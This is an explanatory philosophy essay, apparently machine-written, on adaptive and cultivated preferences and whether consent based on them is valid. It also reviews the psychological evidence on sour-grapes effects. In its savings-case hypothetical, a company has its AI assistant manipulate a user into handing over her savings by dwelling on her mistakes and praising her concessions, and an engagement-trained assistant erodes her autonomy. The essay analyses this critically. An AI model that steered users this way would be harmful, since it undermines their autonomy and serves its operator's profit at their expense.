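# Adaptive preferences and consent from desires the persuader cultivated

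## What are adaptive preferences, and why do they raise doubts about consent?

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because the option she favours is available to her and the alternative is not. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster coined the term in the early 1980s, illustrating it with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Later writers widened the term, and many now use it for people who come to accept, or even value, the terms of their own subordination. A related worry arises when another person, a group or a commercial product has gradually led someone to want something. Both cases matter for ethics and law because people give permission based on what they want, so a problem with the want may also be a problem with the permission.

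### Preference and consent

In the strict sense, a preference is a subjective evaluation that compares two things, in the form "A prefers X to Y" (*Preferences*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006). It differs from a simple desire, which concerns only one thing, and from the claim that X really is better than Y, since people can prefer the worse option. Most writing on adaptive preferences uses the word more loosely, to include desires, values and commitments. The philosopher David Enoch, in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), points out that a woman who supports her community's customs may be acting on principle, which most people would not call a preference, and that the same problems arise either way.

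A person who consents makes permissible something that would otherwise wrong her. Richard Pettigrew's 2026 essay for the Blog of the APA, *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, begins with two ordinary cases. In the first, a visitor admires an ornament, the host says "have it", and the visitor takes it home. In the second, a patient signs a form for a risky operation, and the surgeon operates. Neither the visitor nor the surgeon does anything wrong, but without the host's offer the visitor would be a thief, and without the patient's agreement the surgeon would be committing assault by making the same incision.

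Whether a person consents to an act is a separate question from whether it benefits her. If a competent adult refuses an operation that every doctor recommends, a surgeon who operates anyway still wrongs her. Consent also covers only a particular act under a particular description, so a man who lets a doctor examine him for testicular cancer has not agreed to the same touch for some other purpose.

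According to Enoch, consent can change what others may do because people need that power to run their own lives. If a person's agreement made no difference to what others may do with her belongings, they would not really be hers. Some bioethicists hold instead that consent rules exist mainly to prevent force, fraud and exploitation. On that view, a person who has met with none of these has consented, and it is hard to see why anyone should look into the origin of her wishes. Their origin looks much more relevant if the purpose of consent is to let people run their own lives.

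### The usual conditions, and what they leave out

Bioethicists have worked out the conditions for valid consent in the most detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the person must be competent to decide, have adequate information, and decide voluntarily. Consent is invalid if she was lied to about the risks or coerced. On the usual philosophical definition, one person coerces another by threatening that if she refuses, she will end up much worse off than she is now or ought to be.

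Philosophers disagree about what, besides coercion, makes a decision involuntary. Some think a very attractive offer can cloud judgement enough to invalidate consent. Some think a lack of decent alternatives does so, as when a poor man can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. But a rich patient who must choose between a very unpleasant drug and death also lacks a decent alternative, and nobody thinks her doctor treats her without consent. Voluntariness also comes in degrees, and a risky or intimate procedure requires more of it than a blood test does.

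These conditions concern what the person can understand, what she knows, and what will happen to her if she refuses, but not how she came to want the thing. Leaving out the origin of her desire often seems right. A Jehovah's Witness who declines a blood transfusion on religious grounds is the standard example of a refusal that doctors must respect, and doctors do not ordinarily ask first how the patient came to hold that faith.

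Pettigrew then alters the two opening cases so that the host's family punished her throughout childhood whenever she sought something for her own enjoyment. She grew up always wanting others to have what they want, so she offers the visitor the ornament. She is competent, she knows what she is giving away, and nobody is threatening her. The wish is also her own by any ordinary test, since she avows it, it fits the rest of her behaviour, and she endorses it on reflection. Pettigrew thinks the visitor still does something wrong by accepting, though perhaps less wrong than taking the ornament without asking and certainly less wrong than extorting it.

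The altered surgery case is similar. The operation may cure the patient or kill her. She wants it because she will be unable to work without a cure, and films, schools and parents have taught her that only a productive life has value. Pettigrew again suspects that the consent is not completely effective. In both cases the problem is how the preference was formed, not its content, since generosity can be admirable and people are free to care about work above everything else in their own lives.

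These verdicts rest on intuitions that not everyone will share. The surgery case is the less convincing one, because plenty of people with different upbringings would run a serious risk to escape incapacity and exhaustion. And a visitor who declined the ornament because the host's generosity came from a bad childhood might well insult her. Still, it is hard to hold that a preference's history never matters. John Stuart Mill deplored Mormon polygamy but argued that the state should not forcibly interfere with it, because the women entered it voluntarily. Enoch objects that Mill took this to settle the question without asking what had shaped the women's will, though Enoch also doubts that the state should have stepped in. Consent may be weaker than it looks and still carry some weight, and its weakness does not by itself entitle anyone to take over the decision.

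### Three places a troubling desire can come from

The simplest source of adaptive preferences is a limit on a person's feasible set, the options she can actually get. Enoch describes a teenager who wants above all to compose great music but finds that she lacks the talent. She discovers that she could be a decent philosopher, and in time she comes to prefer philosophy.

In this example, her preference for philosophy is adaptive only if she would now choose it over music even if she could become a great composer. If she always ranked composing first, philosophy second and law third, and now picks philosophy over law because she cannot become a composer, her ranking has not changed and her preference is not adaptive. Nor is it adaptive if she gives up on composing because she learns that it would mean losing most of her friendships, since she has then learned something about how good the option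 is.

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, makes the same point with the example of a gay man in a strict religious community. He may understandably prefer being with a woman and keeping his place in the community to being with a man and being expelled. His preference has adapted only if he comes to prefer relationships with women whether or not he keeps his place, and the two cases would be hard for an observer to tell apart.

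Adaptive preferences can also come from an oppressive upbringing. The usual example, which both philosophers take from Serene Khader, is a woman in a very patriarchal society who eats less than she needs so that her husband and children can have more than they need, although there is enough food for everyone. She values the sacrifice and will defend it to anyone who asks, but she came to value it under pressure from a society that penalises women who do otherwise. Other people have wronged her, whereas the teenager only had bad luck with her talents.

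The remaining source is another party who shapes a desire and later relies on it, which makes the desire a cultivated preference. Advertising is the familiar case. A firm spends heavily to make people want a new breakfast cereal, then cites their desire as the reason for making the cereal. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made the classic complaint about this in *The Dependence Effect* (1958): "One cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." He compared economists who overlook this to a humanitarian who collects money for more hospital beds while the town doctor knocks down pedestrians to keep the beds full.

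Galbraith was asking whether a rich society needs more goods, not whether shoppers consent, but his complaint also applies to consent. A seller who defends a sale by citing the buyer's eagerness is relying on a desire that the seller created.

A cultivated preference need not be adaptive in the strict sense. The shopper can still eat porridge, since no option has closed. In practice, though, a preference can be both adaptive and cultivated. If the hungry woman's husband has spent years praising her restraint, then her preference is partly his work, and he benefits by eating the food she gives up.

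### The savings case

A hypothetical case isolates the problem of cultivated preferences. A woman manages her own savings and prefers it that way. She starts talking to an AI assistant most days, about money among other things. After a year she would rather have the assistant manage the savings, and when it offers to, she agrees. She is competent, the terms are clear and accurate, including the fees, and she could refuse without losing anything. Moving her money without her agreement would plainly have wronged her, so her agreement is needed to make the transfer permissible.

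Suppose first that she asked for the change. At the start of the year she told the assistant that watching her accounts kept her awake, and that she wanted to become someone who could leave money matters to others. The assistant helped her make that change.

Suppose instead that she never asked for this, and that the company behind the assistant earns a fee on every account it manages. The company set up the assistant to steer her. The assistant told her only true things, but it dwelt on her past mistakes, praised her whenever she handed over a small chore, and did not comment on her successes.

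In the last variant, nobody steered her. The developers trained the system to produce replies that users rate highly and come back for. Replies that made decisions for her scored well, so she got more of them, and she gradually lost the desire to decide for herself. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies, and engagement objectives can shape the exchange without anyone intending harm. The pattern does not always escalate, and other influences can weaken it.

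The conversation in which she agrees could be word for word the same in all three variants, and so could her state of mind. Anyone who thinks her consent is good in one variant and defective in another must be basing that judgment on what happened in the year before.

In the case of the profit-seeking company, a defender of the usual conditions for consent can reply that the woman was not properly informed, because she would want to know that the company had steered her. On this view, no new condition is needed. The reply has some force, but the remedy it suggests, disclosure, may not work. Suppose the company tells her everything on the last day, and she says she is glad of the result. She now has the information, but she is weighing it with the attitude to money that the steering produced. The reply is also weaker where the change was a side effect of training, since there was no scheme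 to disclose and the developers may not have known about the effect.

### Almost every preference has outside causes

The outside origin of her new preference probably doesn't explain what is wrong with it, because her old preference very probably came from outside her too. Perhaps a thrifty parent taught her that sensible people look after their own money.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence that such influence is ordinary. The conditions of early life affect people's core values. Adolescents care more than adults about their peers' approval. People often value an option more after choosing it, and they view a medical treatment more favorably when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, though the odds are identical. Kanwal and Tran conclude that interaction with people, institutions and tools helps form preferences, and that this now includes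 interaction with AI systems. Most of the research they cite is about people in general, so it makes the savings case believable but doesn't show how often similar cases occur.

Consent is therefore not void merely because outside influences shaped the preference behind it. Enoch remarks that presumably nobody's preferences are fully self-created, and yet some are autonomous. Pettigrew argues that if every adapted preference lost its claim to respect, people would have very little protection against others who wanted to interfere in their lives, since everyone, including the most privileged, faces limited options and most people adapt to them.

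The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a similar point in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961) against Galbraith, who held that urgent wants "must be original with" the person who has them. Hayek answered that probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and that people learn the rest from one another. He argued that nobody wanted novels until they existed, and that a taste for Jane Austen is no less valuable because a teacher worked to instil it.

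Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He thought this did not happen, because every producer competes with all the others and with the example of friends and neighbours. That is a reasonable claim about markets in consumer goods, but it is less clear that it holds for a year of private conversation with a single assistant, which can fit each reply to the person it is talking to. The woman still has friends, a bank and a newspaper, and how much they counteract the assistant is an empirical question.

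So a theory of consent needs a more specific test than outside influence. In the first variant of the savings case, a rule against outside influence would set aside the agreement of a woman who got exactly the help she had asked for. Enoch asks whether injustice shaped the preference, while Pettigrew (2026), in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, asks what mechanism formed it. Relying on the person's earlier wishes is not neutral either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an assistant that anchors its users to their present values may keep them from the experiences through which people grow.

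## How do sour grapes differ from deliberately changing one's own desires?

Most people at some point stop wanting something they cannot have, and often they are wise to. A runner with a bad knee may take up swimming, come to love it, and be better off. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) tried to distinguish this kind of change from that of the fox in the fable. Both the runner and the fox lose some of their desire for what they cannot have, and later philosophers have found it hard to draw the line between the two cases.

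### The fox and the utilitarian

In La Fontaine's fable, the fox calls the grapes too green and fit only for louts, and La Fontaine asks whether this wasn't better than complaining.

On Elster's account, the fox comes to think badly of the grapes without deciding to. A drive, meaning a psychological force he does not notice, pulls his desires into line with what he can get. Elster saw this as one way people reduce cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that clash.

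Elster used the fox to argue against the form of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, nobody loses anything if the fox never gets the grapes, since he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he will never get them, so his lack of interest cannot justify keeping them from him. In an earlier version (1982), Elster said the problem arises for every variety of utilitarianism, whether it adds up people's welfare or averages it.

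The objection holds even if the fox is happy. A landlord who never repairs the heating, and then points out that the tenants have stopped minding the cold, is arguing in a circle even if the tenants are cheerful. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers conclude that such preferences count for nothing. Elster argued that they are not autonomous, and Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum later criticized them on other grounds.

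The fox also causes trouble for a common idea of freedom. If being free means being able to do whatever one wants, a prisoner can free himself by ceasing to want to leave. Elster avoids this result by counting only autonomous wants. How free a person is then depends on how many things, and how important, she is both free to do and autonomously wants to do. (Economists who rank people's freedom by their preferences face the same difficulty. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* argues that they need no special filter, because a person's overall preferences still show whether having an option matters to her self-expression.)

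That definition requires some way of recognising an autonomous want, and Elster offers a partial test. If a person wants to do something and is free either to do it or not to do it, then necessity did not shape her want, though some other dubious process may have.

The woman in the savings case passes this test because she could have gone on managing her own money. Her new preference is therefore not sour grapes, though it may be suspect for another reason. But the test needs care, because people adapt to what they believe they cannot have, as Colburn (2011) points out in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*. If a year of reminders about her mistakes convinced the woman that she could never manage money well, she might adapt to a limit that did not exist.

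### Other ways in which wants change

Character planning starts from the same frustration as the fox's. Elster opens his chapter with the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's words would be good Buddhism if he had not reached them through an illusion about the grapes. A Buddhist or a Stoic admits that the grapes are sweet and tries to change the desire for them. A higher-order desire, the desire to want something else, guides the change, and Elster thought that a person who changes this way can remain autonomous.

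He also expected the two processes to have different results. The fox belittles what he cannot have, and tends to change his preferences more than his situation requires. The character planner usually teaches herself to like what she can have, and can stop once her wants fit her possibilities.

Learning is also different, because the person finds out something about the options themselves. It can look much like habit, since both tend to produce lasting changes. Mongin's (1991) long assessment of Elster's work, *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, gives the example of a farmer who has worked in the city and goes back to the countryside. He may now know what each life is like, or he may simply be attached to the one he was used to.

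In precommitment, a person changes her options but not her preferences. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the sirens' song would tempt him. Counteradaptive preferences are the opposite of the fox's, because people with them want things more when they can't have them. Elster's example was a man who wants to be in Paris when he is in London and in London when he is in Paris. Mongin objects that this man can leave either city whenever he likes. His wants depend on where he is, not on what he can get, so he is not really the fox's opposite.

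Real cases mix these processes. Mongin discusses a soldier who asks for a posting to the front. Like Ulysses, he restricts his own options, in his case by giving up the chance to stay safe. He may also expect his courage to grow to match his situation once he is under fire, without further effort. If so, he is deliberately using an unconscious process of adaptation to become the man he wants to be. This is a problem for any theory that classifies changes of desire only by whether they were conscious.

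### The composer's ranking

Enoch's teenager, who turned to philosophy because she lacked the talent to compose, shows why an outsider would find adaptation hard to detect. There are at least three rankings she might hold afterwards, and the first is the one she started with:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | composing | philosophy | law |
| Adaptation | philosophy | composing | law |
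| Adaptation that overshoots | philosophy | law | composing |

In every row, she becomes a philosopher and gives the same answer when asked whether she would rather be a philosopher or a lawyer. The top row differs from the other two only in her answer to whether she would compose if she had the gift.

Her contentment does not show that her preference has adapted either. Enoch cites the philosopher Peter Railton on patients with permanent colostomy bags, who report being happier than they had expected, and happier than patients whose bags are temporary. They have got used to their situation but would still rather live without a bag, so their preference has not adapted.

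The bottom row is an example of overshooting. She only had to rank philosophy above composing to be satisfied with her lot, but now she would also rather be a lawyer than a great composer. Mongin doubts that ordinary utility theory can express Elster's contrast between downgrading one option and upgrading another, because the theory has no zero point. Either change could produce the middle row. The bottom row is stronger evidence that she downgraded composing, because liking philosophy more could not by itself push composing below law.

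Enoch argues that the fox's preference is adaptive even if he now believes that the grapes are sour. Plenty of preferences rest on mistakes without being adaptive, but the fox did not get his belief from evidence, so his change of preference is not an ordinary response to information. Being unable to reach the grapes gave him a reason to hope that they were sour and no reason to think so. It produced the belief, which produced the preference.

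Elster proposed two formal signs of autonomy. The first is that the thing a person would like best is something she cannot get, since she has then not trimmed her wants to fit her options. The second, which he suggested more tentatively, is that a change in her options does not reverse a strict preference. The teenager shows both signs in the top row and neither in the middle row.

But suppose she reached the middle row deliberately, by spending several years learning to love philosophy more than music. She has still reversed her ranking, so the second sign counts against the character planning that Elster wanted to defend. Mongin finds that the two signs also conflict in one of Elster's own examples. Elster suggested that the Industrial Revolution made people's wants more autonomous. People could now imagine a fairer industrial society that they wanted but could not have, which fits the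 first sign. The same change also reversed their ranking of the actual industrial society and the one before it, which is inconsistent with the second sign.

### Can rulers make people resigned?

In the cases so far, nobody has set out to change anyone else's wants. Elster thought sour grapes had little to do with the exercise of power, and he criticised the political theorist Steven Lukes for suggesting otherwise. Lukes had written in 1974 that the supreme exercise of power may be to get people to have the desires one wants them to have, by controlling information, the mass media and upbringing.

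Elster found this ambiguous. It might mean that people are resigned because their resignation benefits their rulers, which explains nothing unless someone can show how the benefit produces the resignation. Or it might mean that rulers produce resignation on purpose. Elster thought this implausible, because he classed resignation among the states that are "essentially by-products", which nobody can bring about by trying. Spontaneity is the usual example, since a person who tries to be spontaneous fails because she is trying.

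In *Power*, Lukes (2005) accepts that the passage was ambiguous but rejects the rest of the criticism. He sees no reason why rulers could not instil resignation by manipulation, although anyone who claims they have done so needs evidence. He adds that power can shape desires without anyone intending it, and that feedback mechanisms may well lead subjects to benefit their rulers. He also quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote that Victorian men wanted in a wife "not a forced slave but a willing one" and used the whole force of education to get it.

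Lukes has the stronger argument here. Trying to be spontaneous is difficult because the same person has to make the effort and be spontaneous. A government that wants its subjects resigned, or a parent who wants a child to be modest, does not have that problem, because the effort is made by one person and the result occurs in another. Mongin notes that Elster himself wavered over whether anyone can bring such states about and left the question open.

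Elster is still right to demand a mechanism, and the savings case shows how to meet that demand. The company earns a fee from the woman's new preference, but this doesn't prove that the company caused it. The mechanism is a deliberate plan in the variant where the company set up the assistant to steer her, and a feedback mechanism of the kind Elster asked for in the variant where nobody steered her. In that second variant, users' ratings shaped the assistant's training, which shaped the replies she received.

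### Coherence, covert influence and the person's own appraisal

If one person can plant a desire in another, a good account of how sour grapes differ from character planning should cover planted desires. Elster's account explains less than it seems to. Colburn finds several versions of the distinction in Elster's book and argues that none of them works.

Elster sometimes calls adaptation a purely causal process, but character planning has causes too. He also stresses that adaptation is unconscious, but most people also come to want food or sleep unconsciously, and nobody thinks hunger threatens autonomy. On the most promising version of the distinction, drives shape adaptive preferences, while higher-order desires shape planned ones. Colburn tests this version on an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has learned from childhood to obey her husband. She does not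 want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. If she loses them because of that wish, a higher-order desire has shaped a lower-order one, so the result counts as character planning. But the wish may itself be an adaptation to a society that offers an independent woman very little.

The philosopher David Zimmerman raised a related worry. Someone whose options have shrunk drastically might consciously set out to get rid of every desire that makes her unhappy. It is hard to see how Elster could distinguish this self-abnegation from the character planning he approved of.

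Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, distinguishes the two by whether the person ends up with coherent preferences, as she does after character planning but not after sour grapes. The fox turns against these grapes without reconsidering what makes grapes good, so his new preference conflicts with standards he still holds. A character planner revises her reasons along with her ranking. Zimmerman replied that this overlooks some kinds of adaptation. We can imagine, for instance, a fox who persuades himself that all grapes of that colour are sour. His preferences are coherent, but he is deceiving himself about even more grapes than the first fox.

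Coherence is a poor guide to whether a desire was planted. Suppose the company's assistant changed only the woman's wish about her savings, and she still believed people should look after their own money. She would fail Bovens's test because her new wish would conflict with that belief. If the assistant had also changed her view of self-reliance, her preferences would fit together and she would pass, even though the assistant had interfered with her more.

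Colburn's own proposal does better here. He holds that people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly, and that covert influence prevents them from deciding for themselves. He calls an influence covert if it explains a person's commitment only because she does not see it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. A viewer who learns about the frames may go on wanting ice cream, but she must either find some other reason for wanting it or treat the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox could not go on believing that the grapes are sour if he saw that his only reason was that he couldn't reach them.

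This account doesn't require anyone to intend the influence, so it can apply to the woman whom nobody meant to steer. It can also accommodate the woman who asked the assistant to change her. Colburn allows that a person who has failed to change herself openly might decide to have an expert in covert methods change her, and that decision would still be made openly.

The word "only" causes the difficulty. Whether the company's influence was covert depends on whether it would have worked if the woman had seen what the company was doing, and praise often works on people who know they are being flattered. The family of Pettigrew's host openly punished her as a child for seeking things for herself, and she may have known all along why she grew up so generous. Colburn says only that independence requires freedom from covert influence, so he could add a condition to deal with open pressure, but he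 does not say what it would be.

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. On his view, if the teenager thinks it over and is glad that she now prefers philosophy, nobody else has grounds to call her preference defective. This fits much of ordinary life, and it spares people from having outsiders rule on whether their contentment is genuine.

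Testing whether a person approves of her preference on reflection gives the least protection against someone who plants desires. The cinema viewer may not mind when she hears about the frames and may buy the ice cream anyway, which hardly matters. In the savings case, the year of conversations may have changed the standards by which the woman judges her preferences, so the assistant may have produced her approval as well as the preference. Bruckner acknowledges that not just any reflection will do, and that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. But more careful reflection would not help her much if the assistant had changed the values she uses to reflect.

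### Does the category explain anything?

Dale Dorsey, another philosopher, thinks this whole effort is misplaced. In his view, the fact that a preference is adaptive explains nothing about how much weight it deserves.

The examples above give this view considerable support. The fox's error is wishful thinking, and a gambler who is sure his horse will win because he has bet on it makes the same error, though no option is closed to him. Friedman's obedient wife is troubling because of her upbringing, and she would be just as troubling if nobody could say which of her options had been missing. In the ice cream example, the option was never closed, since the ice cream was on sale throughout. The teenager who now prefers philosophy has adapted in the strict sense, yet most people would say that she should get on with her career. Being adaptive is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make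 a preference suspect, and some other fault seems to explain each suspect case.

A defender of Elster can answer that his argument against utilitarianism does not require the preference to be faulty. The landlord may not cite the tenants' indifference to justify the cold, because the landlord's neglect produced that indifference, however sensible the tenants were to stop minding. Adaptation does explain why this person cannot use this preference as a justification. Dorsey's point still limits this reply, because the landlord's appeal to their indifference would be just as circular if the landlord had talked the tenants out of minding the cold while the heating worked. The justification fails because the landlord caused the preference, and closing off an option is only one way to do that.

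## Do people really come to want what they can get?

Elster and his critics disagree about what is wrong with adapted preferences, but they all assume that people have them. Common sense doesn't settle whether they do, because some people act like the fox while others want a thing more when they can't have it, like a child who craves sweets because her parents forbid them. Psychologists have tested this in experiments since the 1950s. They have found that preferences do shift as the fox's did, but the shifts are mostly small, and some of the best-known results are weaker than they first looked.

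### Dissonance and the forbidden toy

The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that Elster thought changed the fox's mind. Festinger (1962), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared it to hunger because both drive people to seek relief. Suppose a woman has bought one of two good cars and knows that the other had better seats. She can't undo the purchase, so she decides that seats matter less than she had thought. The theory predicts that her opinions will change less if she had a very strong reason for her choice, because she then has less to reconcile.

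This prediction conflicts with the fable. A fox who cannot reach the grapes has an excellent reason for not eating them, so he should feel little dissonance and have little need to call them sour. Festinger accepted this and expected sour grapes mainly when weak pressure keeps people from taking something within easy reach.

He cited an experiment by Elliot Aronson and James Carlsmith with children aged about four. After each child had ranked five toys, the experimenter left the room for ten minutes. He either took the child's second-favourite toy with him or left it on the table and threatened a mild or severe punishment for playing with it. No child touched the forbidden toy. After the mild threat, the children tended to like the toy less than before. They tended to like it more after the severe threat, or when the experimenter had taken it away.

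The missing toy is the closest thing in the experiment to grapes out of reach, and its appeal went up. The toy was gone for only ten minutes, so this hardly refutes Elster, but it does suggest that closing off an option is not enough to make people stop wanting it. The experiment also suggests that gentle pressure can change what people like where harsh pressure fails. This matters for the savings case, where the company used praise rather than threats.

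### Toasters, lamps and a statistical artefact

Most of the evidence comes from a design that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, he had 225 women students rate eight articles, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on an eight-point scale. Most of them then chose one of two articles, which they believed they would keep as payment, and rated all eight again. When the student had rated the two similarly at first and had read no further information about them, the chosen article rose by 0.26 points and the rejected one fell by 0.66, widening the gap by 0.92 points. These figures allow for the tendency of extreme ratings to drift back towards the middle. Thirty students who received an article as a gift, without choosing it, did not come to like it more.

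In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen objected that the ratings could move apart like this even if nobody's preferences had changed. Ratings measure liking only roughly, so a person's choice is further evidence of what she liked all along, and the design sorts people by their choices.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people hurriedly rate a toaster one point above a lamp. In fact, 75 of them prefer the toaster by two points, and 25 prefer the lamp by two points. The hurried ratings match the group's average preference but are wrong for every individual. Each person then chooses the item she actually prefers, and her second ratings are accurate.

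| | First ratings | Second ratings | Apparent shift towards the chosen article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 people who choose the toaster | toaster ahead by 1 | toaster ahead by 2 | 1 point |
| 25 people who choose the lamp | toaster ahead by 1 | lamp ahead by 2 | 3 points |
| Average of all 100 | | | 1.5 points |

Nobody has changed her mind, yet the experiment appears to show a shift of a point and a half. Brehm left out the 48 students who chose the article they had rated lower, but leaving out the 25 lamp-choosers in the example still produces a shift of one point. A comparison group that rated everything twice and never chose would show no shift, because it would still include the people who prefer the lamp. Brehm was reassured that the students he left out had, if anything, also moved towards what they chose, but the lamp-choosers do this too without changing their minds.

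Chen and Risen found a similar mistake in a 2007 experiment in which four-year-olds chose between two stickers, A and B, that they had seemed to like equally. Children who picked A then chose between B and a third sticker, C, which they had seemed to like just as much. They took B only 37 percent of the time. The experimenters had assumed that children with stable preferences would take B half the time, so they concluded that rejecting B had made it less attractive. But a child who picks A over B probably ranks the stickers ABC, ACB or CAB, and B beats C in only one of those orders. Children with stable preferences would therefore take B about a third of the time.

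To find out how much of the usual effect is an artefact, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose afterwards. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places among students who had already chosen, and by 1.75 among those who had not. That difference could easily be chance. However, the students had made a dozen choices for a single poster, so perhaps they had little to rationalise. In another experiment, 100 students expected to receive the print they chose, and the figures were 1.94 and 0.94 places. This difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). If it is real, choosing accounted for about half of the apparent effect.

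Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that Chen and Risen's general theorem is mathematically incorrect as stated, although the artefact can still arise, as in the toaster example. They also point out that ratings spread apart in "blind choice" experiments, where people pick without knowing which option they are picking, so their picks can't reveal what they already liked.

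Johansson (2013) got around the problem by deceiving people about what they had chosen. Participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the picture they had rejected. Many did not notice, and they later tended to favour the face they wrongly believed they had picked. This is strong evidence that choosing can change liking, because any preference shown by the original choice was for the other face. It is also troubling for anyone worried about cultivated preferences, because it suggests that a person may come to like what somebody else selected for her if she thinks she chose it herself.

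An older experiment by Jon Jecker, which Festinger describes, also holds up fairly well. High school girls chose between two pop records. Some received only the record they chose, and others received both. The ratings of the two records moved apart only among the girls who did not get the rejected one. Both groups had made a choice, so the artefact should have appeared in both. Losing the other option seems to have mattered more than choosing did, which is closer to Elster's idea than anything in Brehm's results.

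### Writing against one's own opinion

In Festinger's best-known experiment, he and Carlsmith paid students to tell the next person that a tedious hour of tasks had been fun. Students paid $1 later rated the hour more favourably than those paid $20. On Festinger's account, $20 was reason enough to lie, while the students paid $1 had to make sense of what they had done in some other way.

Later researchers usually asked people to write an essay against their own opinion, and varied how free the participants felt to refuse. In a 1983 experiment, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had students who opposed a campus alcohol ban write in favour of one. Students reminded that they could refuse changed their attitudes far more than students simply instructed to write. The difference was 2.40 standard deviations, compared with the 0.3 or 0.4 typical in social psychology, but each group had only ten people.

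Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated an improved version of the experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They found no significant difference between people who had been reminded of their freedom and people who had not. But people who had argued against their own view ended up with different attitudes from people who had written on a neutral topic.

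So writing the essay seems to change minds, whether or not the writer feels free to refuse. Perhaps people find some of their own arguments convincing. A defender of dissonance theory can answer that reminding people that participation is voluntary does little to make them feel responsible for what they write. That may be true, but it was the standard method, and much of the theory's support came from it. Whichever explanation is right, if an assistant asked the woman in the savings case to list the advantages of giving up her accounts, she might become a little more willing to give them up.

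### Goals that people have failed to reach

The fox in the fable jumped for the grapes and missed, rather than choosing between two bunches. *Sour grapes and sweet victories* points out that earlier studies had not tried to separate the effects of choice, effort and failure on how much people value an outcome.

Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent studied how people respond to failure in six experiments with 1,304 people in the United States and Norway, which Pedersen (2020) summarises in *Greener grass or sour grapes?* In most of them, people took a practice version of a cognitive test and received false feedback. According to Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, half were told that they were in the bottom 20 percent and half that they were in the top 20 percent. Everyone then predicted, on a scale from zero to ten, how happy a top-10-percent score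 on the real test would make them. People who believed they had done badly predicted less happiness. They also said that the test had little to do with who they were or with their future success.

Then the experimenters gave everyone a top score, and people who had "failed" the practice were just as happy as the rest. The effect appeared in two preregistered replications, so it is better supported than most in this area. But it is an effect on what people *expect* to enjoy. They underrated a top score while it looked out of reach, and enjoyed it as much as anyone once they had it. Adaptation in the strict sense requires that people still turn the goal down once they can reach it. The experiments didn't test this, and the participants' delight at a good score suggests that many would not turn it down.

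Failure doesn't always lower the happiness people expect from later success. In *The impact of current failures on predicted well-being for future success*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave 168 people a "fun quiz" on guessing weights and quantities, and told them they had done well on one part and badly on the other. Participants expected more happiness from a later success on the part they had failed. In a further experiment with 407 people, failure lowered predicted happiness only when the test threatened their view of themselves. People seem to devalue a goal mainly to protect their self-esteem, and less because it is unavailable.

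*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) may come closest to showing adaptive preferences in the strict sense. Its participants judged future political and social outcomes that they were not responsible for, without having chosen or failed at anything. When they cared about the matter, they found an outcome more desirable the likelier it seemed. A theory of resignation needs this effect, although finding a likely outcome less bad is still far from ranking it first.

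### Being content and wanting something else

People's happiness may not match their preferences, as with the colostomy patients Enoch discusses, and researchers have measured both. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Dylan Smith and colleagues followed patients for six months after surgery and found that only those with a permanent colostomy became more satisfied with their lives. Apparently, the hope of getting rid of the bag made it harder to adapt to it.

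Psychologists call this return of good spirits hedonic adaptation. To measure preference, they ask a different question, such as how many years of life a patient would give up to live without the condition. *Hedonic Adaptation and the Role of Decision and Experience Utility in Public Policy* (2008), by George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel, discusses colostomy patients who report being about as happy as other people but also say they would give up some of their remaining life to have normal bowels again.

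People often do well after giving up a goal. Nautilus' *The Surprising Benefits of Giving Up* describes a review of 235 studies, which found that adjusting one's goals after an obstacle is often the healthier response.

Not everyone gets used to hardship. Andrew Clark, Conchita D'Ambrosio and Simone Ghislandi, in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (2016), used surveys that followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, and it showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. This counts heavily against the idea that the poor soon stop minding. It is weaker evidence about people who were born poor, who have no better period of their own to compare with and who worried Amartya Sen most. The surveys also measured satisfaction rather than desires, and a person can lower her ambitions and still be miserable.

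### From minutes to years

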